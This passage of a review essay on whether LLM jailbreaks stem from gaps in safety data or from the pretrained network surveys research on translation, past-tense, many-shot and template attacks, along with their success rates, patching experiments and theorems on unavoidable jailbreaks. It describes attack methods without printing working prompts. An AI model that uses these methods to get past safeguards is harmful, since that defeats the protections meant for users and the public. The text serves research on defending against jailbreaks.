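The new request has no term of its own in the training loss, so the model learns to refuse it only to the extent that its gradient aligns with those of the requests in the training set. Suppose the average inner product is 4 for a reworded English request and 0.04 for a Zulu translation. A step that raises the log-probability of refusing the English request by 0.1 then raises it by only 0.001 for the Zulu one. Doubling the weight on refusals doubles both increases, so the Zulu increase is still a hundred times smaller. A developer who relied on raising this weight would probably see needless refusals in English long before reliable refusals in Zulu, whereas adding a few Zulu examples would directly train the model to refuse Zulu requests.

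The formula does not clear the pretrained network of blame, because the inner products depend on how that network represents the two requests.

### Rarely used languages

A coverage gap is dangerous only if the model can understand the input. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 could often understand low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in four low-resource languages would have succeeded at least once on 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for four widely used languages.

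GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong but gave harmful answers to only 29%. Most of the remaining answers were unclear, and often the model just named the language or translated the request. The protection that remained came mostly from the model's poor understanding of the requests.

The same tests suggest that developers can close a gap once they know about it. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with about a third of encoded requests. On the version that Yong and colleagues later tested, a common encoding worked on 0.19% of requests, and they suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard. They attributed their translation results to the neglect of smaller languages in safety training, but they could not inspect OpenAI's data and acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works, not why.

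Those results no longer hold for most leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which presents a benchmark in English and Korean, also repeated an older ten-language test on 13 models. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, 24.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the less common languages, while Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe. Larger gaps remained in Mistral Large 3 (8.8 points) and the small Llama 3.1 8B (17.4 points). Overall, the models had become about equally safe across languages, but more than a fifth of their answers were unsafe even in the common ones.

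Small open models can still have a very large gap between languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in the most common languages, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. These figures are probably too high, because the test counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even when the model had misread the request.

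Ifebi and colleagues gave Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, the same Korean requests in ordinary Korean script and in Latin letters. It failed to refuse 14% of them in Korean script and 98% in Latin letters. Some of its answers to the Latin-letter requests may also have been confused, but a model can evidently learn to refuse in a language without learning to refuse in every way of writing it.

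*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, concludes that vulnerability still rises as languages become rarer. Its evidence includes the 79% figure for GPT-4 from 2023, but also recent work on 12 Indian languages in which safety fell steadily as the amount of available text decreased. This conclusion is compatible with evidence that the gap has closed if it has closed mainly in large, well-funded models.

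Translation may also no longer add much to other attacks. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in four African languages. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. Attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded in 53% to 84% of cases in English, depending on the model, and in 42% to 71% in Swahili.

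Native speakers who rewrote the prompts and adapted them during the conversation raised the jailbreak success rate in Zulu from 49% to 62%. Human attackers also raised the rate from 73% to 88% in English, where no translation was needed. Most of the gain in Zulu could therefore have come from adapting to the model's answers, although Marx and Dunaiski attribute such gains to better translation.

It is unclear why the language gap closed in the leading models, because their developers keep their safety data private. They may have added refusals in more languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) cites an earlier study of 30 languages, by Deng and colleagues, as showing that fine-tuning works against this weakness. Or refusals learned in English may carry over better to other languages in stronger models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) note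 in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that several experiments had found that preference training in English carries over to other languages, probably because models represent the same concept similarly in each. In that case, the gap closed because the pretrained network improved, and developers didn't have to add data in other languages.

### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a gap that can be exploited without unusual language. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. A single rewording worked against GPT-4o for 57% of the requests, compared with 1% when the requests were made directly. With 20 attempts per request, the success rate reached 88% according to one judge and 65% according to another. The same number of attempts raised the rate from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet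 and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

The paper also compares past-tense rewording with an older attack, optimised suffixes from an earlier project. The suffixes worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, worked on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently dealt with the known attack without making the newer model more resistant to the unknown one.

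The team then added the missing cases by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each followed by the same short refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 requests. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in.

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense ASR, 20 attempts | Borderline harmless requests refused |
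|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples closed the gap, even for requests the model had not seen in training. This is the most direct evidence for the data view, but at 5% the model also refused more than a fifth of harmless requests (last column), so part of the improvement may have come from a general readiness to refuse. The 2% row is more convincing, since the attack success rate fell by two thirds while needless refusals rose by only three points. The experiment did not include a second model fine-tuned on the same number of present-tense refusals, which would have shown whether the tense of the examples mattered or just their number.

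The original failure may also have a cause other than missing data. Future-tense rewording worked less well than past-tense rewording, succeeding on 61% of requests with GPT-4o and only 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. The second explanation doesn't really involve a gap, because ordinary training data contain many good answers to historical questions, and a model could have learned from them that such questions deserve an answer.

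OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, still answered 78% of the requests, though often more vaguely. Comparable tests on text models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *PAST2HARM* (2026) extends the attack to models that work with images, and argues formally that a model will refuse present-tense requests at least as often as past-tense ones. The argument assumes that safety datasets consist mostly of present-tense commands, which outsiders cannot check.

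### Large sets of attack prompts

Developers can try to cover many kinds of attack at once, since attackers may find another gap if developers add only one missing tense. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the best-known public attempt, a dataset called WildJailbreak. The paper extracted about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. It then used language models to disguise harmful requests by combining two to seven tactics at a time.

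The full dataset has about 262,000 prompts with answers, of four types: direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The team removed all refusals from a set of general instruction data, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on that set combined with different parts of this dataset. Every run used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the differences between the models come from the data.

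| Safety data added | ASR, direct requests | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, DAN templates | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
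| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to other direct requests, but it stopped only about a fifth of the previously successful WildJailbreak attacks. Training on jailbreak-style examples worked better against jailbreak attacks than against direct requests. Both results fit the claim that a model learns to refuse the kinds of input it was trained on, and that this refusal partly carries over to other kinds.

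The most informative comparison is between training with and without harmless prompts written in the jailbreak style. When all the jailbreak-style training prompts were harmful, the model resisted WildJailbreak attacks almost perfectly, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in the same style. It had probably learned to recognise the style rather than the harm. Attacks using DAN templates, a separate collection of jailbreaks written by users, still worked 44.3% of the time. Adding harmless prompts in the same style to the training data lowered that figure to 16.0%. Style no longer predicted the right answer, so the model had to attend to the request itself, and what it learned generalised better.

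More safety data did not always help. The team also tried a mixture of older public datasets, one of which contained DAN prompts. The resulting model complied with 66.0% of direct harmful requests, more than the model trained without safety data. On the DAN templates, it complied 27.3% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on all of WildJailbreak. This is probably because two of the older datasets consist of answer pairs in which even the preferred answer can be poor. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate that answer anyway, so a dataset that covers an attack can still teach the wrong response to it.

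It is less certain how much the protection extends to different kinds of attack. The DAN templates came from another source, but they rely on role play and invented rules, which WildJailbreak covers heavily. Optimised suffixes or Zulu translations would have been a better test of protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Patching from a single example

Large datasets take time to build, and new attacks appear in the meantime. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how quickly a developer could react after seeing only one successful prompt from each of six attack strategies. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each prompt that made other harmful requests, then used these to fine-tune a filter that checks each request before it reaches the main model.

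Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Across both test sets combined, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter had only the original six prompts, repeated many times, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations.

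Some of the altered versions do seem to test whether the filter generalizes. For the cipher strategy, the filter was trained on two encodings and tested on a third. Others were less new than they seem. The altered version of one strategy added translated words, misspellings and random characters, all of which another strategy in the training set already used. None of the six strategies was entirely missing from training, so the experiment shows that a patch covers close variants of a known attack, but not whether it covers an unfamiliar kind of attack.

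The best patch also changed a separate filter. The patch shows that examples can teach a system to recognise an attack, but the main model's refusals stayed as weak as before, so someone who runs an open-weight model without the filter would gain nothing from it.

### A published jailbreak that still worked

Quick patches help only if developers apply them, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of several leading open-weight models, has a poor record of doing so. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025).

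In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model blocked every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The unmodified jailbreak worked on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, one of them a prefilling attack, each worked on 99.6%.

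Struppek and colleagues call this an unpatched vulnerability, but outsiders can't tell which of two explanations is right. DeepSeek may never have trained the new model on the published prompt, in which case the vulnerability remained because DeepSeek neglected a gap in its training data. Or DeepSeek may have trained against the prompt and failed, which would count against the view that data can fix the problem.

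The first history seems more likely, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of three models that did better under attack than without it in the MLCommons benchmark. A model that withstands one set of familiar attacks but fails completely on another public prompt has probably had uneven training. The comparison is loose, though, because the requests and judges differed and the FAR.AI testers chose attacks that would break this model.

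Because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are public, an experiment could settle whether missing data is at fault. Someone could train the model to refuse a few hundred variants of the published prompt, then test it on new variants and on the other two attacks. If only the new variants stopped working, the original attack had succeeded because nobody had patched it. If the other two attacks stopped working as well, the missing data had mattered more widely. The FAR.AI test did not include this training, so it shows how badly a known gap can persist but gives very little evidence about whether examples would have closed it.

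Late patches are also of limited use for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the unpatched copy. Developers therefore have to cover an attack before release or accept that it will always work on that version.

### Removing knowledge from the pretraining data

Developers usually close a coverage gap by extending safety training. They could also remove dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for this approach in open-weight models, with the aim of creating a safeguard that survives tampering.

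Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the network, and a jailbreak or further fine-tuning can bring it out. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a prompt cannot retrieve the method. The attacker has to supply the knowledge, which is much harder than removing a refusal.

GPT-4's behaviour in Hmong is a rough example of how a model's lack of knowledge can limit harm. The model rarely refused requests, but its answers were often not useful. Filtering the training data would aim for the same effect on dangerous subjects, without making the model worse at everything else.

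Filtering the training data keeps facts out of the model's memory, but a user can still supply them by pasting a technical paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. A capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from ordinary textbook science.

Many harms need no rare knowledge. Harassment, fraud and propaganda require the same writing skills as a polite letter, and a model without those skills would not be useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that the past-tense attack tended to work best on requests that needed only general knowledge, which is the hardest kind to filter out. Filtering is therefore a promising defence for a few narrow subjects with severe consequences. It does not make a model more likely to refuse, so the model remains just as easy to jailbreak on all other subjects.

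### Whether data could ever cover enough

The usual objection to the data view is that nobody can collect examples of every possible prompt. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that a preference dataset cannot feasibly cover everything in the pretraining text, so the model's behaviour will always be unpredictable in some regions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* and call jailbreaks inevitable, however large the dataset.

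No dataset can contain every fact, so a model must sometimes reason from incomplete information and make mistakes. This explains why models state falsehoods, but it is a weak argument that gaps in the data cause jailbreaks. A model does not need to know every fact to decline a request for a bomb recipe, and it can always err safely by refusing too much.

The better reply to the objection is that training has never required an example of every case, only enough examples of each kind of variation for the model to handle the rest. Suppose attackers can vary a request in ten ways, such as its language, tense or fictional setting, with five options for each. That makes almost 10 million combinations but only 50 options. If a model that has learned each option can also handle combinations of them, 50 sets of examples are enough.

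WildJailbreak gives this reply some support. Its 5,700 tactics form about 16 million possible pairs. The main training run used 50,000 disguised harmful prompts with at most seven tactics each, so it covered at most about 7% of the pairs. Yet only 1.7% of new attacks from the same source succeeded. Unless a few tactics dominated both the training prompts and the new attacks, the model must have resisted many combinations that were not in its training data. Similarly, training on fifty past-tense requests was enough to protect a model against fifty others.

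It is hard to know which prompts count as a separate kind. Before 2024, a developer listing the languages, ciphers and role-play scenes to cover in training would have had little reason to add the past tense. R2D2, one of the models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested, had been trained against optimised suffixes, but past-tense rewording still worked on 98% of requests. A list that includes Korean may need a second entry for Korean in Latin letters. Developers can find some of the missing entries by testing their own models, but an attacker can exploit any that remain.

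Covering more kinds of attack also takes more training data. In the WildJailbreak experiments, 2,000 safety examples made a large difference, but it took up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general ones, for the model to respond properly to more than 95% of both harmful and harmless prompts. For each new kind of attack, the data must include similar but harmless prompts as well as refusals, or the model starts to refuse anything that resembles the attack.

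## The case that the weakness comes from the pretrained network

Safety training starts from a network that has already learned almost everything it can do. Those who trace jailbreaks to pretraining argue that this network already contains the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. In their view, safety training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the ability to give them, whatever objective and examples the developer chooses. The prompts that bring those answers back depend on how pretraining happened to arrange the network.

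One way to test this is to pretrain a network several times, give each version the same safety training and see whether the same jailbreaks work on all of them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on small models.

### The same training, different weak points

They began with DataDecide, a public collection of models that covers 25 pretraining recipes, each a body of text with its own sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three base models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, which made 150 models. The training was SFT on a mixture that included safety data, followed by DPO.

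Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation $r$ between the profiles of each pair of models and corrected it for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

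The reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each profile would correlate with one built from a fresh set of answers from the same model. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected value is 0.80.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Near-certain jailbreaks that carry over | Success of one model's worst prompts on the other |
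|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A near-certain jailbreak is a prompt that the model fails to refuse at least 90% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model and compares their success on the other model with their success on the first.

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a recipe. A profile on 50 random prompts identified a model's pretraining run from all 75 about 98% of the time.

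Even the seed does not determine the weak points. The team pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed and the same text in the same order, but small uncontrolled differences in GPU arithmetic made the runs diverge. Models built on these reruns and on the original correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for models sharing a base model.

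The models still had a lot in common. Squaring the correlations shows that one model's profile predicts about 61% of the variation in the profile of a model with a different recipe, compared with 97% when the two share a base model. Some of this agreement exists because certain templates are strong against almost any model and certain requests are easy to refuse. When Chang and colleagues estimated and subtracted these general effects on 1,212 of the prompts, the advantage of sharing a base model over sharing only a recipe rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The pretraining run therefore matters most for which combinations of template and request get through.

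### How often a model breaks

The recipe matters much more for a model's average non-refusal rate, where it explained 49% of the variance across the 150 models. The base model within each recipe explained 32%, and the safety-training seed explained 19%.

This is compatible with the first result because a correlation doesn't depend on the averages. Suppose one model fails to refuse three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another fails 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their profiles correlate perfectly, although the second model is 20 points worse. A third model with rates of 50%, 10% and 30% has the same average as the first, but their profiles have a correlation of −0.5. Changing the recipe tends to make a model somewhat more or less compliant on all prompts, as in the first comparison, while another pretraining run on the same text mostly changes which prompts work.

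The 49% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. It is also a share of a modest difference, since the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 percentage points. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked them in the opposite order from a comparison using all six models per recipe. Someone who tested only one model per recipe could easily mistake luck in pretraining for an effect of the data.

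### What the experiment can settle

All 150 models were trained on the same safety data, so the team checked whether the result depended on that dataset. For the three base models from one recipe, they replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public datasets and left DPO unchanged. The advantage of sharing a base model was 0.178 with the new data and 0.175 with the old.

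The pattern therefore was not limited to one dataset, but each figure compares models trained on the same safety data, so the figures do not measure how much a model's profile changes when its safety data change. Measuring that would require training two copies of a base model, one on each dataset, and correlating their profiles. A correlation near 0.98 would mean that the choice of data hardly affected which prompts worked, while one near 0.8 would mean that it mattered about as much as the pretraining run.

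The experiment also cannot show whether the objective or the data matters more, because every model was trained with the same SFT and DPO losses. The 0.984 result shows only that the order of the safety examples has little effect on the profile.

Counting refusals is a crude measure of harm, especially in models this small. WildGuard also missed many refusals. Its labels showed the models failing to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but checking them against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and still found that copies of one base model agreed more closely, by 0.156, though the interval ran from 0.036 to 0.294.

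The prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can search for new ones. A patient attacker might break all 150 models with a different prompt for each, so the results are weak evidence about whether pretraining determines how hard a model is to break. Much larger models may also behave differently. The advantage of sharing a base model was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 for the same recipe at 1 billion, but this range of sizes is too narrow to predict what happens in commercial models.

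People who blame gaps in the data can accept all of this. In the gradient formula given earlier, the spread of refusals depends on how the network represents each prompt, so the same training can leave different gaps in two networks. If it does, a developer who has patched the gaps in one model will have to search for them again after the next pretraining run.

### Proofs that some prompt will always work

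Some theorists argue that no safety training can be enough. Su and colleagues, whose theorem came up earlier with the KL term, begin with a result about pretraining. Let $h$ be the share of prompts in the pretraining text that concern something harmful. On those prompts, the gap between the model's answers and the text it learned from is at most the model's overall error divided by $h$. If the overall error is 0.01 and 5% of the prompts are harmful, the gap is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model must imitate harmful text quite well. If only 0.5% are harmful, the limit is 2, which rules nothing out because the gap can never exceed 1. The limit is therefore weak when harmful text is rare, as filtering the pretraining data aims to make it.

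Their theorem on jailbreaks can be put in simplified symbols:

$$\Pr(\text{a jailbreak exists}) \ge 1 - Mv$$

A model responds to a given harmful request with a probability distribution over possible answers. $v$ is the share of all possible distributions that are too far from the harmful ones for an attacker to close the distance by rewording the request. $M$ measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in that protected region, compared with scattering them at random. If $v$ is 0.001 and $M$ is 100, at least 90% of models have a jailbreak. If $M$ is 1,000, this lower bound falls to zero.

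Safety training is meant to make $M$ large, and the theorem sets no limit on how large it can be. A model that responded only to the content of a request would also weaken the bound, because rewording the request could hardly change its answers. Su and colleagues call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but jailbreaks that are unavoidable in this sense can still become rarer. Their own change to the KL term lowered the average success rate across ten attacks and the plain requests from 42.0% to 37.0%.

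Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ is the distribution of text from the bad component, $P_+$ is that of the good one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. By Bayes' rule, a prompt $x$ changes the odds between the two:

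$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(x)}{P_+(x)}$$

An attacker writes text that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the other component. If the two differ by a KL divergence of at least $D$ per sentence, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about $e^D$. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $D = 5$. The bad component then has about a 33% share after four sentences and almost 99% after five.

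The theorem scores behaviour from −1 to 1 and supposes that the bad component never scores above some negative number $\gamma$. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Because $\alpha$ enters through a logarithm, even large reductions in it do little to defend a model. Reducing it from one in a billion to one in a billion billion adds only about four sentences at $D = 5$. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds about one more sentence.

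Any distribution can be divided into a better and a worse part, so describing the model as a mixture of the two requires almost no assumptions. The proof makes stronger assumptions in requiring that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that the bad part keeps producing bad output after every possible prompt. The guarantee would fail if the bad part sometimes switched to refusing, so training a model to recover from a harmful start would work against the second of these assumptions.

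Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the badly behaved component. They estimated that about three sentences of its output would make the ordinary chat model behave badly too, and in practice it took a similar number. This reasonably supports the mechanism, but they tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model may be easier to draw into a disagreeable tone than into giving instructions for a weapon, which it has been trained more strongly to refuse.

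Their comparison with the pretrained model suggests that the weakness may not be entirely inherited. $D$ was about five times larger after RLHF, and the team conjectures that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. If training cuts $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in a billion and $D$ stays at 4, the necessary prompt grows from about one sentence to five, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula. If $D$ also rises to 20, one sentence is still enough, and safety training would have created part of the weakness.

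A prompt can be proven to exist and still be hard to find. A commenter on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* pointed out that every encrypted system can be defeated by entering the password, and is safe because the password is too hard to find. Another commenter had cited Wolf and colleagues as proving that a prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper, which proves only that a prompt can make the whole model behave about as badly as its bad component.

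### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

If a model treats its prompt as evidence about how to behave, adding more examples of bad behaviour should have a steadily growing effect. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this by filling the context with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, five examples did not work at all, while 256 worked consistently. The results followed a power law:

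$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer})\big] = C\,n^{-s} + K$$

$n$ is the number of examples, and a lower value on the left-hand side means the harmful answer is more likely. $C$ sets the starting height of the curve, $s$ sets how quickly examples take effect, and $K$ is a floor. When $K = 0$, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where $C$ sets the intercept and $s$ sets the slope.

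Suppose an attack works once the left side falls to 1. With $C = 8$, $s = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the attacker needs 64 examples. Doubling $C$ raises the number to 256, which a long context can still hold. Halving $s$ instead raises it to 4,096. A lasting defence therefore has to reduce $s$ or raise the floor.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary SFT and RLHF raised the intercept but did not reduce $s$. They then trained models specifically on attacks with up to ten examples, using both SFT and reinforcement learning, and again only the intercept changed appreciably. Harmless tasks such as trivia questions followed the same kind of curve. This suggests that the attack uses in-context learning, the general ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Models acquire this ability in pretraining. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family picked up the harmful pattern faster. These results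 are better evidence for an inherited weakness than the theorems because the team varied both the training method and the data. The researchers left open whether a different kind of training could work.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) connected these curves with the mixture picture by fitting a formula based on Bayes' rule to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning had lowered the starting probability that the task was harmful behaviour, but enough examples still raised it almost to 1. Other formulas fitted the data about equally well, so the experiment does not prove that models reason by Bayes' rule.

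Arora and colleagues' experiments on toy models suggest that the amount and method of training also matter. They pretrained small networks on sequences from five random processes, then trained them to favour one. A little SFT mostly changed the probability the network assigned to each process, and larger networks needed more SFT to suppress the other four. DPO changed more of what the network had learned about the processes, but it also worsened its predictions for the favoured one. They suggest that instruction tuning may leave harmful behaviour accessible because it uses so little computing power compared with pretraining.

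### When the slope did move

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) later contradicted the finding that fine-tuning leaves the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in proper answers. The slope became much flatter and in several cases disappeared. On attacks with 48 examples of insults, the share of appropriate answers rose from about 4% to at least 97%. On one set of harmful questions it rose from about 55% to 98%, and answers also improved on two sets from sources not used in training.

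The model kept the ability that the attack exploits, since it learned a new task from examples as well as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests. Developers can apparently teach a model to learn from most examples in its context while ignoring examples of harmful behaviour.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the wider range of their training data. Half of their attacks imitated the labels that mark who is speaking in a conversation, and without these attacks the protection did not extend beyond the training set. The length of the attacks may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 insults or 49 harmful answers and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested attacks longer than those in training. On one set of harmful questions a small slope remained, and they estimated that jailbreaks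 would return at around 256 examples, about four times what the model's 8,192-token context could hold.

Adding text to the prompt can also help. Anil and colleagues found that placing refusals before an attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, but written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt substantially reduces success on both open-weight and commercial models. In-context learning can also favour refusal. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) concludes that developers have hardened leading models against plain lists of harmful examples, though not against every way of reframing the task.

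### The same dispute about image classifiers

Researchers had already argued over whether the objective or the data causes image classifiers to mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Su and colleagues borrowed their proof strategy from this research. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues described a simple mathematical case in which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed to resist attacks grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. On this account, a classifier with a suitable objective can still fail under attack because it has seen too little data.

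Ilyas and colleagues replied in effect that the type of data matters as well as the amount. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the right label, and that classifiers learn them because ordinary training rewards accuracy from any source. The team built a training set that largely excluded these patterns, and a classifier trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. But to build the set they needed a classifier that had already been through adversarial training, which uses a different objective, so the result did not separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

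The comparison with language models is loose. A small change to an image does not change its correct label, but any change to a prompt is visible and may change what the user is asking for. These classifiers also had no separate safety training stage, so the dispute offers no direct evidence about weaknesses that survive from pretraining.

### Whether jailbreaks reveal the wrong goal

The forum post mentioned above treats jailbreaks as evidence of inner misalignment, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The post argues that no labeller marks a recipe for nerve gas as a good answer, and that a model trained on much of the internet can recognise the request as harmful. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to prevent such answers. Yet translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense has often been enough to get an answer. The post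 concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people do harm. It treats this as evidence against "alignment by default", the hope that capable models will readily adopt common human values because their training text is full of them.

The results of Chang and colleagues fit this reading, since models with the same training seem to have learned slightly different versions of the rule. But a gap in the data would also leave a model with a narrow substitute for the rule. The post's reply is that a lack of robustness alone does not explain why models seem to recognise the harm and help anyway. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model recognises the harm at the moment it complies, which a list of successful prompts cannot show.

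One critic in the comments objected that a language model has no single goal to get wrong. It can imitate many characters, and a role-play attack replaces the well-behaved assistant with another one. The post's author accepted much of this but answered that users need the whole model to be safe, including any character an attacker can bring out. Some jailbreaks also work without any change of character.

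Other commenters argued that someone who has been deceived may still have good values. Many jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be right, and a model that believes the story is gullible rather than malicious. This fairly describes those attacks, but it does not explain why translating requests into Zulu worked on GPT-4, because a translation gives the model no false reason to help.

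The post also relies on the claim that people break new models within days of release. That is no longer a safe generalisation, because FAR.AI's testers found no broadly effective jailbreaking method for the two products, although filters may explain their resistance. The post says that a fix found after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

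## Experiments that try to separate objective from data

The explanations so far predict different outcomes when a developer changes one part of training and leaves the rest alone. Since 2024 several teams have tried this, mostly on small open-weight models. Their results are harder to interpret than they look, because changing the objective often means changing the data too.

### Whether the two can be separated

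Suppose a developer gives each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$. The gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

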